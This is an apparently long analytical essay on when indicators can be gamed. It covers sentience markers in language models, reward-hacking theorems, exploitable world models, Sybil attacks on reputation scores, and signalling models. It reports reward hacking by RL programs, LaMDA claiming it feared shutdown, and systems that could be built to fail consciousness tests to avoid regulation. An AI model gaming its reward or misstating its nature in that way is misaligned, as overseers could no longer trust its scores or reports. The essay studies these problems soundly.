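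A single trial can't show how common such failures are. At a National Academies forum, Fleming said that a common approach is to find a biological measure that correlates with the desired outcome, show that a treatment affects it, and take a "leap of faith" that patients will benefit. He added that they often don't. That is an expert's judgement, not a measured failure rate. A correlation can still suggest which surrogates are worth testing, but it can't replace a trial that counts deaths.

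### Signs of feeling in animals and machines

Researchers who doubt a surrogate can eventually check it by counting deaths. Sentience, the capacity to have feelings, can't be checked this way because nobody can directly observe what another being feels. Scientists who study animals instead rely on *markers*, behaviours or bodily features that make it more likely that an animal is sentient. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discussed these markers in an essay for *Aeon*, also carried by York University's news site, YFile (2023).

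Some of the best-established markers are signs of pain. An animal may nurse a wound until it heals. It may give up something it values to avoid a harmful stimulus, but only once the stimulus is severe enough. Or it may avoid a place where it was hurt and prefer one where it received a painkiller. Such evidence has changed people's opinions about octopuses, crabs and lobsters, which UK law now recognises as sentient.

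Andrews and Birch argue that similar behaviour is much weaker evidence in an AI system that has learned from human data. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine leaked his conversations with LaMDA, one of the company's language models. LaMDA had told him that it deeply feared being turned off, which it said would be exactly like death. Lemoine concluded that it was sentient. Google called his claims wholly unfounded and fired him for violating its data security policies.

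In a human, such a statement is good evidence of fear. But LaMDA's training data contained a lot of human writing about fear and death, and Google had designed it to produce text like a human's response to the same prompt. It could therefore have produced the same words without feeling anything. Andrews and Birch call this the *gaming problem*. Their use of "gaming" includes cases where the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone, or has no intentions at all. In the notation above, P is sentience, and the training data are a part of Z that can produce the marker without sentience.

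The problem also occurs outside language. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained expressions, so that trainee doctors can learn how hard to press during an examination. The robot registers the pressure and converts it into an expression modelled on a human one. Its designers weren't trying to convince anyone that it was in pain, but its expressions are still no evidence of pain, because the pressure affects them only through Z.

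Andrews and Birch conclude that a marker open to gaming "loses its evidential value". This is right for the robot, but it may be too strong as a general rule. A statement of fear has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 only if a system without feelings would be just as likely to produce it as a system with them. Training on human text makes a system without feelings much more likely to produce the statement. That pushes the ratio towards 1, but it doesn't show that the ratio gets there. Nobody knows how a sentient language model would talk, so nobody can calculate the ratio for a language model's statements.

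The same uncertainty applies when a system denies having feelings. In *AI and Consciousness*, Comșa (2026) quotes a Google model that answered "No" in March 2026 when asked whether it was conscious. Comșa, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks this very likely came from the training developers use to shape a model's answers, not from genuine self-assessment. She also cites a kind of self-report that can be checked. When asked how they wrote a piece of text, models sometimes claim to have read it aloud to hear how it flowed, which they had no means of doing. This shows that a model's account of itself can come from human habits of speech rather than from anything the model did, though it doesn't show that models have no feelings.

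Andrews and Birch's comparison shows that language models have this route to the markers and animals don't. As Birch said in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, nobody has to worry that a mouse has learned what humans find persuasive and decided to persuade them. But animals may have other routes. Nursing a wound helps an animal survive whether or not the wound hurts, so natural selection could in principle have produced the behaviour as a reflex without any feeling. To show that an octopus feels pain, scientists still have to make the reflex explanation unlikely, which is why they look for many different markers.

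Some writers suggest doing the same for AI systems. Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, accepts that a system could game a single marker but argues that clusters of markers from independent sources keep some of their value. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, likewise think that passing several tests could be grounds for believing a system is conscious, though further evidence might overturn those grounds.

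This reply depends on the markers being independent. Suppose an animal shows five markers, each four times as likely in a sentient animal as in a non-sentient one. If the markers are independent among both sentient and non-sentient animals, all five together are 4⁵, or 1,024, times as likely in a sentient animal. Now suppose a non-sentient language model has an 80% chance of showing all five, because it learned them from the same body of text. Even if a sentient model were certain to show them, the full set would be only 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely in a sentient model as in a non-sentient one. Adding more markers that the model could have learned from the same text would hardly strengthen the evidence.

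Mikeda also proposes giving more weight to signs of consciousness in systems that nobody designed to show them. She contrasts Replika, a companion app designed for emotional relationships, with OpenClaw, a program that carries out tasks on a user's computer. OpenClaw agents have posted autobiographical accounts on the site Moltbook, although their developers didn't design them to. This rules out deliberate design as an explanation for the posts, but the agents run on language models trained on human writing, and that training could explain the posts without consciousness.

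Evidence about how a system works internally would depend less on what it says, and Mikeda requires such evidence before she will draw stronger conclusions. Training on a book can teach a model how people describe pain without changing the model's basic design. But developers choose that design, and Fernandez and colleagues point out that developers could build a system specifically to pass tests of consciousness, or to fail them if passing would bring unwelcome regulation.

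## Proofs that a safe measure is either empty or equivalent to the goal

Step 3, that every useful indicator can move for other reasons, depends on step 2, which is an empirical claim. Some theorists have instead proved similar conclusions. They assume that whoever responds to a measure can choose from a wide range of actions, and show that almost any measure will rank some of those actions in the wrong order.

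The closest of these results comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is the designer's numerical measure of how well the program is doing, but it may differ from what the designer wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when pursuing a higher reward could make the program's behaviour worse.

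### Policies, returns and visit counts

A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do in every situation. It can involve chance, as in "at the top of the stairs, turn left 70% of the time". Its *expected return* is the total reward it would collect on average over many runs. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward one step from now counts 90% as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts 81% as much.

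The *visit count* of an action in a situation is the average number of times the policy takes that action there, with later occasions discounted in the same way. The expected return J of a policy π is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where R is the reward for taking action a in situation s, F is the visit count, and the sum runs over all situations and actions. A shopping bill works the same way, with rewards as the prices and visit counts as the quantities. Comparing two reward functions is like pricing the same baskets from two different price lists.

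Two reward functions form an *unhackable pair* if no switch from one available policy to another raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Otherwise, the pair is hackable. Here one reward function is the measure the program optimizes, and the other gives the true value of what it does.

Some pairs are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A *trivial measure* gives every policy the same value, so it never rises or falls, but it also can't distinguish good policies from bad ones. *Equivalent measures* rank all the available policies in the same order, so one never rises while the other falls. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other pairs are unhackable.

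### The cleaning robot

The main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the three rooms equally, so their true values are [1, 1, 1], but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, which makes the measure [1, 1, 0]. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this measure is safe. To raise its score, the robot has to clean at least one more of the rewarded rooms. At worst, it stops cleaning the kitchen in exchange, so the true value can't fall.

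Rewarding only attic cleaning, [1, 0, 0], is not safe. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but their true values are 1 and 2.

The owner might also simplify the measure by ignoring small differences. If the true values are [1, 1.5, 2], a measure of [1, 1, 1] is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same measure fails, because the robot will prefer the attic and the bedroom (worth 2.5 together) to the kitchen alone. As a rough guide, Skalse and colleagues suggest that an owner can leave out details that together matter less than any single detail kept. They found no simple exact rule. To be certain that a measure is safe, the owner has to check that it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from their true values.

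"Safe" here means that the measure and the goal form an unhackable pair, which rules out only changes that raise the score and lower the true value. Under [1, 1, 0], a robot that switches from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic raises its score from 0 to 1, while the true value stays at 1. The switch is an unrelated route, so step 3 holds even for this safe measure.

### What chance does to a safe measure

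Now suppose the robot can choose how often to clean each room.

| What the robot does | True value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Always cleans the kitchen, and the attic half the time | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Always cleans the attic and nothing else | 1 | 1 |

Switching from the first row to the second raises the measured value and lowers the true value, so [1, 1, 0] is no longer safe. The same result is possible without a coin toss if half a clean attic is worth half as much as a whole one, because the robot could clean half of the attic every time.

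The same problem affects any score with a threshold. Suppose a school wants the highest possible average mark but publishes only its pass rate, with a pass mark of 50. Every student who passes has a higher mark than every student who fails, but the pass rate can still rise while the average falls. If one teaching method would bring every student to 45, and another would bring half of them to 55 and leave the rest at 20, the second has the better pass rate (50% against 0%) and the worse average (37.5 against 45). Skalse and colleagues give a similar example, in which the true reward is a smooth hump and the measure is a single step.

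The result follows from averaging, and the proof is short if policies can begin with a lottery. Suppose a pair of measures is unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best by both measures and some policy is worst by both, since otherwise switching between the two measures' best policies, or between their worst, would raise one measure and lower the other. In a lottery between the best policy and the worst, both values rise linearly with the chance of drawing the best. Any other policy must therefore match one of these lotteries in true value and one in measured value. If these lotteries differ, one halfway between them is better than the policy by one measure and worse by the other, which an unhackable pair doesn't allow. So every policy matches a single lottery on both measures, and the two measures rank all the policies in the same order.

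The robot example illustrates the argument. The best policy is to clean everything (true value 3, measured value 2), and the worst is to clean nothing (0 and 0). The policy in the first row of the table has a true value of 1.5, the same as a lottery with a 50% chance of cleaning everything and otherwise cleaning nothing. Its measured value is 0.5, the same as a lottery with a 25% chance. A lottery with a 37.5% chance, halfway between the two, has a true value of 1.125 and a measured value of 0.75. Switching from the first-row policy to this lottery would raise the measured value by 0.25 but lower the true value by 0.375.

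### Theorem 1 and its exception

This proof assumes a robot that can pick a policy at random at the start and keep to it. Researchers more often study policies without memory, where the robot chooses afresh each time it reaches a situation. In a corridor, a robot that tosses a coin once to choose its direction will reach one of the ends, but one that tosses it at every step will wander. Mixing policies without memory therefore doesn't simply average their results, so Skalse and colleagues needed a different proof.

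Their Theorem 1 applies whenever the available policies include an open set, meaning that at least one policy can have all its probabilities adjusted slightly in any direction. In that case, if two measures form an unhackable pair and neither is trivial, they must be equivalent.

The proof relies on the expected return being linear in the visit counts. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The return is the sum of each reward multiplied by its visit count, so each measure is like a hillside with a constant slope over these points. If the two hillsides slope in different directions, some small step raises one measure and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues showed that small adjustments to a policy's probabilities can produce a step in any direction that the visit counts allow, so such a step leads to an available policy. This can be avoided only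 if both hillsides slope in the same direction. Because their slopes are constant, the measures then agree about every policy, not just the nearby ones.

In the paper's abstract, Skalse and colleagues write that two reward functions "can only be unhackable if one of them is constant". This is stronger than what they proved. The robot's measure [2, 2, 2] isn't constant, yet it always gives the same ranking as [1, 1, 1], however the robot randomizes its choices. The theorem allows this because the two are equivalent. Taken literally, the abstract would mean that a safe measure can't be informative, but the theorem allows an informative one if it ranks everything exactly as the goal does.

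An equivalent measure is the exception that step 3 of the argument left open, an indicator whose causes all act through the property. For the robot that can choose its probabilities freely, the measure has to be an exact multiple of the true values. The equivalence holds only for the policies on the list. If the owner counts clean rooms with a camera and the robot learns to hold a photograph of a clean kitchen in front of the lens, the new option breaks the equivalence.

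The theorem applies even if a program considers only policies that already score well, because the set of policies within a fixed distance of the best score also contains an open set. Suppose the robot considers only policies that score at least 1.9 out of 2 on [1, 1, 0]. One of them always cleans the attic and the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time, for a true value of 2.9. If the robot switches to cleaning just the attic and the bedroom, it gains 0.1 on the measure and loses 0.9 in true value. Limiting the robot to policies with almost no randomness doesn't prevent this either.

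### Choosing from a finite list

The original robot, which either cleans each room or doesn't, has only eight policies. Skalse and colleagues' result for finite lists like this one is more hopeful. Whatever the true values are, they form an unhackable pair with some measure that is neither trivial nor equivalent to them.

The proof starts from the true values and changes them gradually until they point the opposite way. At some stage the measure must reverse its ranking of two policies, and just before the first reversal it ranks some policies equally but hasn't reversed any. For the robot, we can start from [1, 1, 1] and lower the reward for the kitchen. At [1, 1, 0], cleaning the kitchen ties with doing nothing. If the owner lowers the reward any further, the robot loses points for cleaning the kitchen, which is a reversal. A continuous range of policies has no stage with ties but no reversals,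 because the measure starts to reverse some rankings as soon as its slope changes direction.

The theorem as first published needed a correction. It required only that at least two policies on the list have different visit counts. But if there are exactly two policies and the goal prefers one of them, any nontrivial measure either agrees with the goal or reverses it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the visit counts must not all lie on a single line. A longer list can also break this condition. If the robot can only choose to clean the kitchen never, half the time or always, the visit counts lie on a line, and every measure rises steadily, falls steadily or stays flat along it. The correction is minor, as the paper says, because most real lists of options meet the condition easily.

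The finite result is still of limited help to a designer. It guarantees that a safe measure exists, but not that the measure will ignore the details the designer wants to ignore. In a world with two situations and two actions, which allows four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that any reward function that gives three of the policies the same value must give the fourth that value as well, so a designer who wanted to treat just three of them alike would end up with a trivial measure. Checking whether a measure is safe also requires knowing how the goal ranks the options, which is often what the designer was using the measure to find out.

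### How much a bad trade costs

The theorems show that a bad trade exists, but not that anyone will find it or that it will do much harm. Two measures for the robot with a free choice of probabilities illustrate this.

| Measure | Switch | Change in measured value | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 0.99] | From always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic 99.5% of the time | +0.005 | −0.005 |
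| [1, 1, 0] | From always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic 1% of the time | +0.01 | −0.99 |

Both measures are hackable, and Theorem 1 doesn't distinguish between them. But under [1, 1, 0.99], no change that raises the score can reduce the cleaning done by as much as a hundredth of a room, and few owners would mind a loss that small. Under [1, 1, 0], a change that raises the score slightly can reduce the cleaning done by almost a whole room.

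A bad trade can also be a step toward a good result. A robot that maximizes [1, 1, 0] will clean both the attic and the bedroom, for a true value of at least 2. If it started from the policy worth 1.5, the owner ends up better off, even if the robot passed through the policy worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict" because it counts any pair of policies that the two measures rank in opposite orders, even if the better policy is so elaborate that no program would find it. They point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would rank solving climate change below clean plates. A simple policy with a low score and a high true value is more worrying. The program might adopt such a policy early in training, and the designer might come to trust the measure before the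 true value falls as the score rises further. Defining hacking relative to the policy that the program starts from would leave out many of the irrelevant pairs.

They also suggest counting a disagreement only if the loss in true value exceeds some threshold, or weighting each disagreement by how likely the program is to encounter it. They warn that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their paper mentions experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately gave programs faulty rewards. The programs hacked the reward in five of the nine settings. Judging by the theorem, the rewards in the other four were presumably hackable too, but training didn't lead the programs to hack them.

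Elsewhere in the paper they go further and argue that rewards learned from data are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The first part is a reasonable reading of the theorem, since a learned reward will hardly ever match the goal exactly. The second part follows only if "safely" means "with a guarantee that nothing will get worse". Someone who would accept a small loss, or who optimizes the measure only mildly, needs evidence about how large and how likely the losses are, which the theorem doesn't provide.

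### When the forecast is wrong instead of the goal

A planner with exactly the right goal can still choose badly if it is wrong about what its actions will do. A satnav designed only to save the driver time can recommend the slower of two routes if its traffic estimates are wrong. In reinforcement learning, a *world model* is a program's forecast of what will happen after each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model *exploitable* if some policy does better than another according to the model but worse in the real world.

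The paper's main result, the counterpart of Theorem 1, is that if the available policies include an open set, every world model is trivial, exploitable, or equivalent to the real world in how it ranks policies. The earlier proof doesn't work here because the expected return is linear in the rewards but not in the probabilities of what happens next. The newer proof instead compares the slopes of the forecast and real returns. The model is exploitable if some small change to a policy raises its forecast return and lowers its real one. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, the two slopes always point the same way there. Each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, and the paper shows that for such functions, agreement in one small region implies the same ranking everywhere. The argument also works for rewards, so Theorem 1 is a special case.

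For finite lists of policies, the paper finds no counterpart to the guarantee for rewards. In its counterexample, one policy earns a reward at every step, another never earns any, and a third earns it in only one of two situations. The three policies rank in the same order whatever the world model predicts. No interesting safe model exists for this list, but only because every model is equivalent to reality and so none can mislead.

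The paper also measures how bad a disagreement can get. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest error that the model makes about the probability of anything that could happen after a single action, and let ε be the size of disagreement that the planner will tolerate. A disagreement exceeds this tolerance only if the model prefers one policy by more than ε while reality prefers the other by more than ε. The planner can rule out such disagreements as long as its *effective horizon*, which is 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor of γ, is no longer than the *safe horizon*

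H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

If ε is 1, the value of one step's full reward, and δ is 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate, so that δ is 0.0001, lengthens the safe horizon only about ninefold, to 101 steps, because errors compound along a plan.

These horizons are measured in planning steps, not calendar time. Eleven steps take eleven seconds for a robot that decides every second and eleven years for a forester who decides once a year. The safe horizon limits how far ahead each plan looks, so a planner can keep using the same model for decades if δ stays the same and each plan looks only a few steps ahead. Beyond the safe horizon, some models with that δ will fail, but others may not.

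Unlike Theorem 1, this result ties a level of accuracy to an amount of planning, which is the kind of answer needed in step 4. But the planner has to know δ, which means knowing how wrong the model can be in the situation where it is least accurate. The result also covers only worlds with a finite number of situations and actions, as do the results of Skalse and colleagues.

### Reputation scores and fake identities

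A very different proof concerns the scores that online markets and file-sharing networks use to help strangers decide whom to trust. These systems compute each user's score from users' reports about their dealings with one another. A dishonest user can create fake identities, known as *Sybils*, and have them file reports about each other.

A score is *symmetric* if it depends only on the pattern of reports, so renaming the users would not change anyone's score. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that any nontrivial symmetric score can be manipulated with fake identities. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, summarizes the result as showing that any such system is "theoretically vulnerable to sybil attacks".

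For example, suppose a market has 1,000 users, of whom Bea has the best score and Carl has a poor one. Carl creates 1,000 fake identities and has them file an exact copy of every report. The market now consists of two identical halves. Swapping the names in one half with those in the other changes nothing, so a symmetric score must rate the fake Bea as highly as the real one. Carl can then trade under the fake Bea's name. Any user ranked below someone else can gain in the same way, so a score that prevents this must rank everyone equally, which makes it trivial.

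Trivial scores resist the attack. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) mention "trivial, but useless schemes" that meet their requirements, and set them aside because such schemes wouldn't encourage anyone to cooperate. The other exception in Theorem 1, an equivalent measure, isn't possible here. A symmetric score depends only on the pattern of reports, and Carl's copied pattern is identical to the honest one, so the score can't rank users by reliability.

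The proof doesn't apply to asymmetric scores, because each user calculates them from their own point of view. One method, *max-flow*, treats trust as water in pipes. Suppose Ann's past dealings with Dan give her a pipe to him with a capacity of 10, and Dan's dealings with Carl add a pipe with a capacity of 3. Carl's score, as Ann sees it, is the most water that can reach him from her, which is 3. Carl can create a thousand fake identities and connect them with enormous pipes, but all the water from Ann to any of them has to pass through him, so none can score more than 3. Copying the market also fails, because the only route from Ann to the fake Bea is through Carl.

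The drawback is that there is no single score for everyone to consult. According to Traupman's abstract, a system must be fully personalized to be proof against fake identities. Ann also gives a score of 0 to any newcomer whom nobody in her circle has dealt with, however honest the newcomer is.

Even asymmetric scores can fail when each identity can use its own score to get benefits. In a file-sharing network, users with good scores get files from others. *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) studies scores based on the work each user has done for others minus the work they have received. Suppose Ann trusts John because he has sent her files. If John truthfully reports that Kim, a stranger to Ann, has sent him files too, Ann becomes willing to help Kim. But Ann can't tell Kim from a fake identity John has created, so John can make the same report about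 the fake, and Ann will help it even though it has done no work. Seuken and Parkes concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, such attacks bring unlimited benefit for no work.

Stannat and colleagues objected that John did have to work, because Ann wouldn't have believed him if he had never sent her any files. Once they counted that work as part of the attack, the theorem no longer held, and they report that Seuken and Parkes agreed. Stannat and colleagues then proved new impossibility results using further assumptions about how scores respond to reports.

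They also showed that max-flow is less secure than it looks when judged by this standard. It meets Cheng and Friedman's test, because no fake identity can outscore its creator. But Carl's thousand fakes can each have a score of 3 with Ann, or 3,000 in total. This doesn't help him if he wants one excellent reputation, but it helps a lot if every identity with a score of 3 can ask Ann for a file. Some later designers aim for less than full immunity. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) investigate the trade-offs in making a decentralized score that is widely applicable, needs no trusted party and resists fake identities, and describe their system as "Sybil tolerant".

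## Indicators that are hard to move without the property

Carl could copy a whole market of traders because he could create fake identities freely. Most indicators are harder to fake, and a few seem impossible to fake because getting the good reading means having the property. If any useful indicators are impossible to fake, step 2 is not true of everything that varies, and step 3 is false.

### Sprints and proofs

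Running 100 metres in 10.9 seconds proves that the runner was able to do it, because the run is an exercise of that ability, whereas passing an exam is only evidence of mastery. Someone without the ability has no chance of running that time, so the likelihood ratio is infinite. Training and better shoes can both produce a faster run, but only by making the runner able to run faster.

Formal proofs are similar. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A theorem is by definition a statement that can end such a list, so any statement with a correct proof is a theorem. We can call indicators of this kind *constitutive*, because the reading is part of what it means to have the property.

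Such an indicator protects only against people faking a better result. A sprinter who can run 100 metres in 10.9 seconds can also jog it in 15. If race organisers give a head start to runners with slow trial times, a fast runner can easily get one by running the trial slowly on purpose.

A fast time also shows only that the runner could run that fast in those conditions. A coach picking a relay team wants to know how fast someone will run next month, without a strong tailwind or a banned drug. The drug does make the runner faster, so it counts as an unrelated route to a fast time only if the property is speed without drugs, rather than speed on the day. For much the same reason, athletics officials don't accept a 100 metres record if the tailwind was stronger than two metres per second. The word "fairly" in "fairly timed" stands for a list of channel conditions.

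The coach usually sees a recorded time instead of the run itself, and that time can be wrong because the timekeeper started the stopwatch late or the track was short. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019) discuss the difference between conduct and the record of it while asking whether people could game a decision-making algorithm if they knew how it worked. They separate "altered conduct", in which people change what they do, from "altered input", in which they falsify the data (both terms come from earlier work by Bambauer and Zarsky). In one of their examples, an employer prefers tall applicants for a job stocking shelves. An applicant who is 5'1" can't become taller, but someone could in principle falsify the record of her height. They think altered input matters little in practice, since employers can often rely on verified data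 or get it from a third party.

A formal proof needs a checker, normally a computer program, and a fault in the program could let an invalid step through. Mathematicians can reduce this risk by keeping the checker short enough to read, or by running a second one that other people wrote. Neither precaution helps if the statement doesn't mean what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. They should write that for every number *n* there is a prime *p* such that *p* is greater than *n* and *p* + 2 is prime. By mistake they write that for every *n* there is a prime *p* such that, *if* *p* is greater than *n*, then *p* + 2 is prime. This can be proved in one line by choosing *p* = 3 every time, since 5 is prime. The checker correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem doesn't imply that there are infinitely many such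 pairs.

None of this refutes the objection. A run in 10.9 seconds still proves that the runner can run that fast, just as an equivalent measure never misranks the options on its list. But people learn about the run through an instrument, and step 2 is true of the instrument. Relying on the instrument is still an improvement, because officials can guard a clock, a tape measure and a wind gauge much more easily than an examiner can guard everything that might affect a mark. Better instruments can't fix the badly worded statement, because there the indicator is constitutive of a property that nobody wanted to know about.

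### Spence's model

Cofone and Strandburg also borrow a distinction from game theory between an *index*, which is something about a person that they can't alter, and a *signal*, which is something they can. Relying only on indices can still fail, because people can mistake a signal for an index. The designers of the polygraph, or lie detector, treated blood pressure, breathing and sweat as indices of lying. But people can learn to control them, reportedly without much effort, and emotions unconnected with lying can produce the same readings.

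A signal can be informative even if everybody knows that anyone can send it. The economist Michael Spence gave the standard explanation in a 1973 paper on job markets. Suppose employers can't see which workers are able, but pay an extra 10 units to anyone who holds a certificate at or above some level. Each level takes time and effort equivalent to 1 unit of pay for an able worker and 2 for the others, who need twice as long to prepare. The course doesn't make anyone more able.

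If employers require level L, an able worker who gets the certificate gains 10 − L, and any other worker gains 10 − 2L. The certificate is worth getting for able workers if L is below 10, but for the others only if L is below 5, so any required level between 5 and 10 separates the two groups. At level 6, an able worker gains 4 by getting the certificate, while any other worker would lose 2 and so doesn't get it.

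A less able worker could reach level 6 at a cost of 12, and the employer would never know. So step 2 is true of the certificate, because anyone can take the unrelated route, but nobody who lacks the property does. The certificate is informative because of the *cost gap*, the difference between what a good reading costs people with the property and people without it.

Now suppose that a coaching industry grows up and makes the certificate easier for the less able.

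| Cost per level to the others | Required level must exceed | Able workers keep at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.25 | 8 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | no level separates | – |

Employers can offset some coaching by raising the required level, but that makes the certificate more costly for able workers. Once coaching has cut the others' cost to 1, everyone gets the certificate if the level is below 10, and nobody does if it is above 10. If an employer leaves the requirement at 6, it stops separating the two groups well before that point. The others find level 6 worthwhile once their cost falls below 1.67, which is still two thirds higher than the able workers' cost.

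A bigger reward has the same effect even if nobody's costs change. With a reward of 15, a less able worker who reaches level 6 gains 3. Level 6 separates the groups only for rewards between 6 and 12, so an employer who raises the reward for the certificate can stop it from separating them, even if nobody finds a new way to cheat. The change is sudden in this model, but in practice it would be more gradual because some people can game an indicator more easily than others.

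The model also shows that an informative signal can be a waste. Suppose half the workers are able, employers can't tell which ones, and competition makes employers pay what a worker is worth on average. Everybody then gets an extra 5. If employers introduce the certificate at the lowest level that separates the two groups, the able get an extra 10 but spend slightly more than 5 on the certificate, and the others get nothing extra. Every worker is worse off, and the employers pay the same total and gain only the knowledge of who is able. That knowledge could be valuable if it helped them give people suitable jobs, but this simple version of the model leaves that out.

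### When gaming is plausible

Cofone and Strandburg apply this reasoning to an employer who wants to promote someone hardworking. Asking employees whether they would work hard is useless, since anyone can say yes. Announcing the promotion and watching who works hard is better, because hard work is harder to fake. But an idle employee could keep it up for a few weeks and then stop. An indicator like this is therefore harder to fake the longer someone has to keep it up.

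Hiding a property can also have drawbacks that discourage people from trying. Suppose customs officers know that drug smugglers tend to pay cash for plane tickets at the last minute. A smuggler could book two weeks ahead with a credit card, but Cofone and Strandburg point out that this may not be worth it, since cash leaves less of a trail and smugglers may not know their plans that early.

"Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy" argues that disclosing how an algorithm works leads to harmful gaming only under several conditions. The indicator must be loosely connected to what the decision-maker cares about. People must be able to change the features the algorithm uses, understand enough about how it combines them, and find the change worth making. The change must also make the decision worse. The paper concludes that companies and governments exaggerate the threat of gaming when they use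 it as a blanket argument for secrecy.

The last condition excludes more than one might expect. Someone who starts paying their debts on time because they learn that lenders look at late payments has probably become a better borrower. Even faking can make a decision more accurate. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a parole system that is meant to detain people likely to commit violent crimes but predicts rearrest for any offence. A prisoner who isn't violent but is likely to be arrested for drug use might game the indicator by lying about her addiction, and the system would then release her, as it was meant to.

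I find two parts of their case weaker.

First, they claim that tightly connected indicators are harder to game. This is true if "tightly connected" means that the indicator is much harder to move without the property than with it, but a strong correlation in past data doesn't establish that. Central banks chose definitions of money that had tracked national income closely, but a bank could still easily relabel a deposit. Second, they argue that complicated algorithms are hard to game because people would have to understand the formula and change many features together. But someone who can submit many slightly different applications may find one that works by trial and error, without understanding the formula.

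### When studying is the cheapest way to a good grade

In Spence's model people can't acquire the property, so they can only decide whether to acquire the signal. Students can acquire mastery, and a teacher would like the exam to make them do so. An index such as height would be no use for this, because although students couldn't game grades based on height, those grades would give them no reason to study.

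*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when people who only want a good score will choose real improvement. In its main example, a teacher sees only students' marks on a test and on homework. Each student has limited hours to spend studying, cheating on the test or copying homework answers from the internet.

Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 marks to the test and 2 to the homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. Studying is then the worse way to raise either mark. But if the test counts for a share *w* of the grade and the homework for the rest, an hour adds this much to the grade:

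- studying: 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2
- cheating: 3w
- copying: 3(1 − w)

Studying is the best choice when *w* is between one third and two thirds. If the test counts for everything, cheating is the best choice.

Whether any suitable weighting exists depends on how cheaply a student can replace studying. To match the marks from one hour of studying, a student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, which is 20 minutes more. If cheating and copying each added 5 marks an hour, 24 minutes of each would be enough. The student would save 12 minutes and could use them to raise the marks further, so no weighting would make studying worthwhile. In general, the teacher can induce the student to spend all their time studying only if

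s₁/c₁ + s₂/c₂ ≥ 1

where s₁ and s₂ are the marks that an hour of studying adds to the test and the homework, and c₁ and c₂ are the marks that an hour of cheating or copying adds to them.

The "only if" holds because a student who can replace studying with something that takes less effort will always do so. Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved the converse, that if no such replacement exists, some set of weights makes studying the best choice. The proof uses a standard result about linear optimization to show that, under some weights, no other activity adds more to the grade per hour than studying. The condition doesn't depend on how many hours the student has or on how quickly extra effort stops raising marks, although the right weights depend on both.

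They also proved that if any grading rule that rewards higher marks can induce students to study, then some weighted sum can too. If no weights work, a more complicated rule of this kind won't work either.

The result explains when combining several weak indicators helps. Studying raises both the test and homework marks, while cheating on the test or copying homework raises only one. Suppose a website sold answers to both, and an hour on it added 3 marks to each. Then 40 minutes there would raise the marks as much as an hour of studying, and no weighting of the two marks would favor studying. The markers of sentience in language models have the same weakness, because training on human text can produce all of them together.

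The grade is still hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. With equal weights, a student who studies for five hours adds 10 to their grade, and one who cheats for ten hours adds 15 but learns nothing. But a student who has ten hours and wants the highest possible grade will study for all ten, which adds 20.

The teacher has to know how many marks each activity adds per hour, and Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that students know this too and choose the best option. A student who wrongly believes that cheating adds 5 marks per hour may cheat even when the weights are well chosen. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to people who don't fully understand the rule or how their own effort affects the result. It also covers pass-or-fail decisions, where people want only to be reasonably sure of passing.

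### The handicap principle

Biologists face a similar puzzle about animal signals. Males of some species have conspicuous features that reliably indicate their health or condition. A weak male would gain by seeming strong, so something must stop him from growing the same feathers or making the same call as a strong one.

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that the harm a signal does to its sender stops a low-quality male from faking it. A peacock's plumage makes survival harder, so a male who survives with it must be in good condition. Zahavi called such features handicaps, and later extended the idea to all animal signals as the *handicap principle*, according to which a signal must handicap its sender to be reliable. Many biologists were sceptical until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which honest signals evolve if each further increase in the signal reduces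 a low-quality male's fitness more than a high-quality male's. This is the same condition as in Spence's model, with fitness in place of money. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right.

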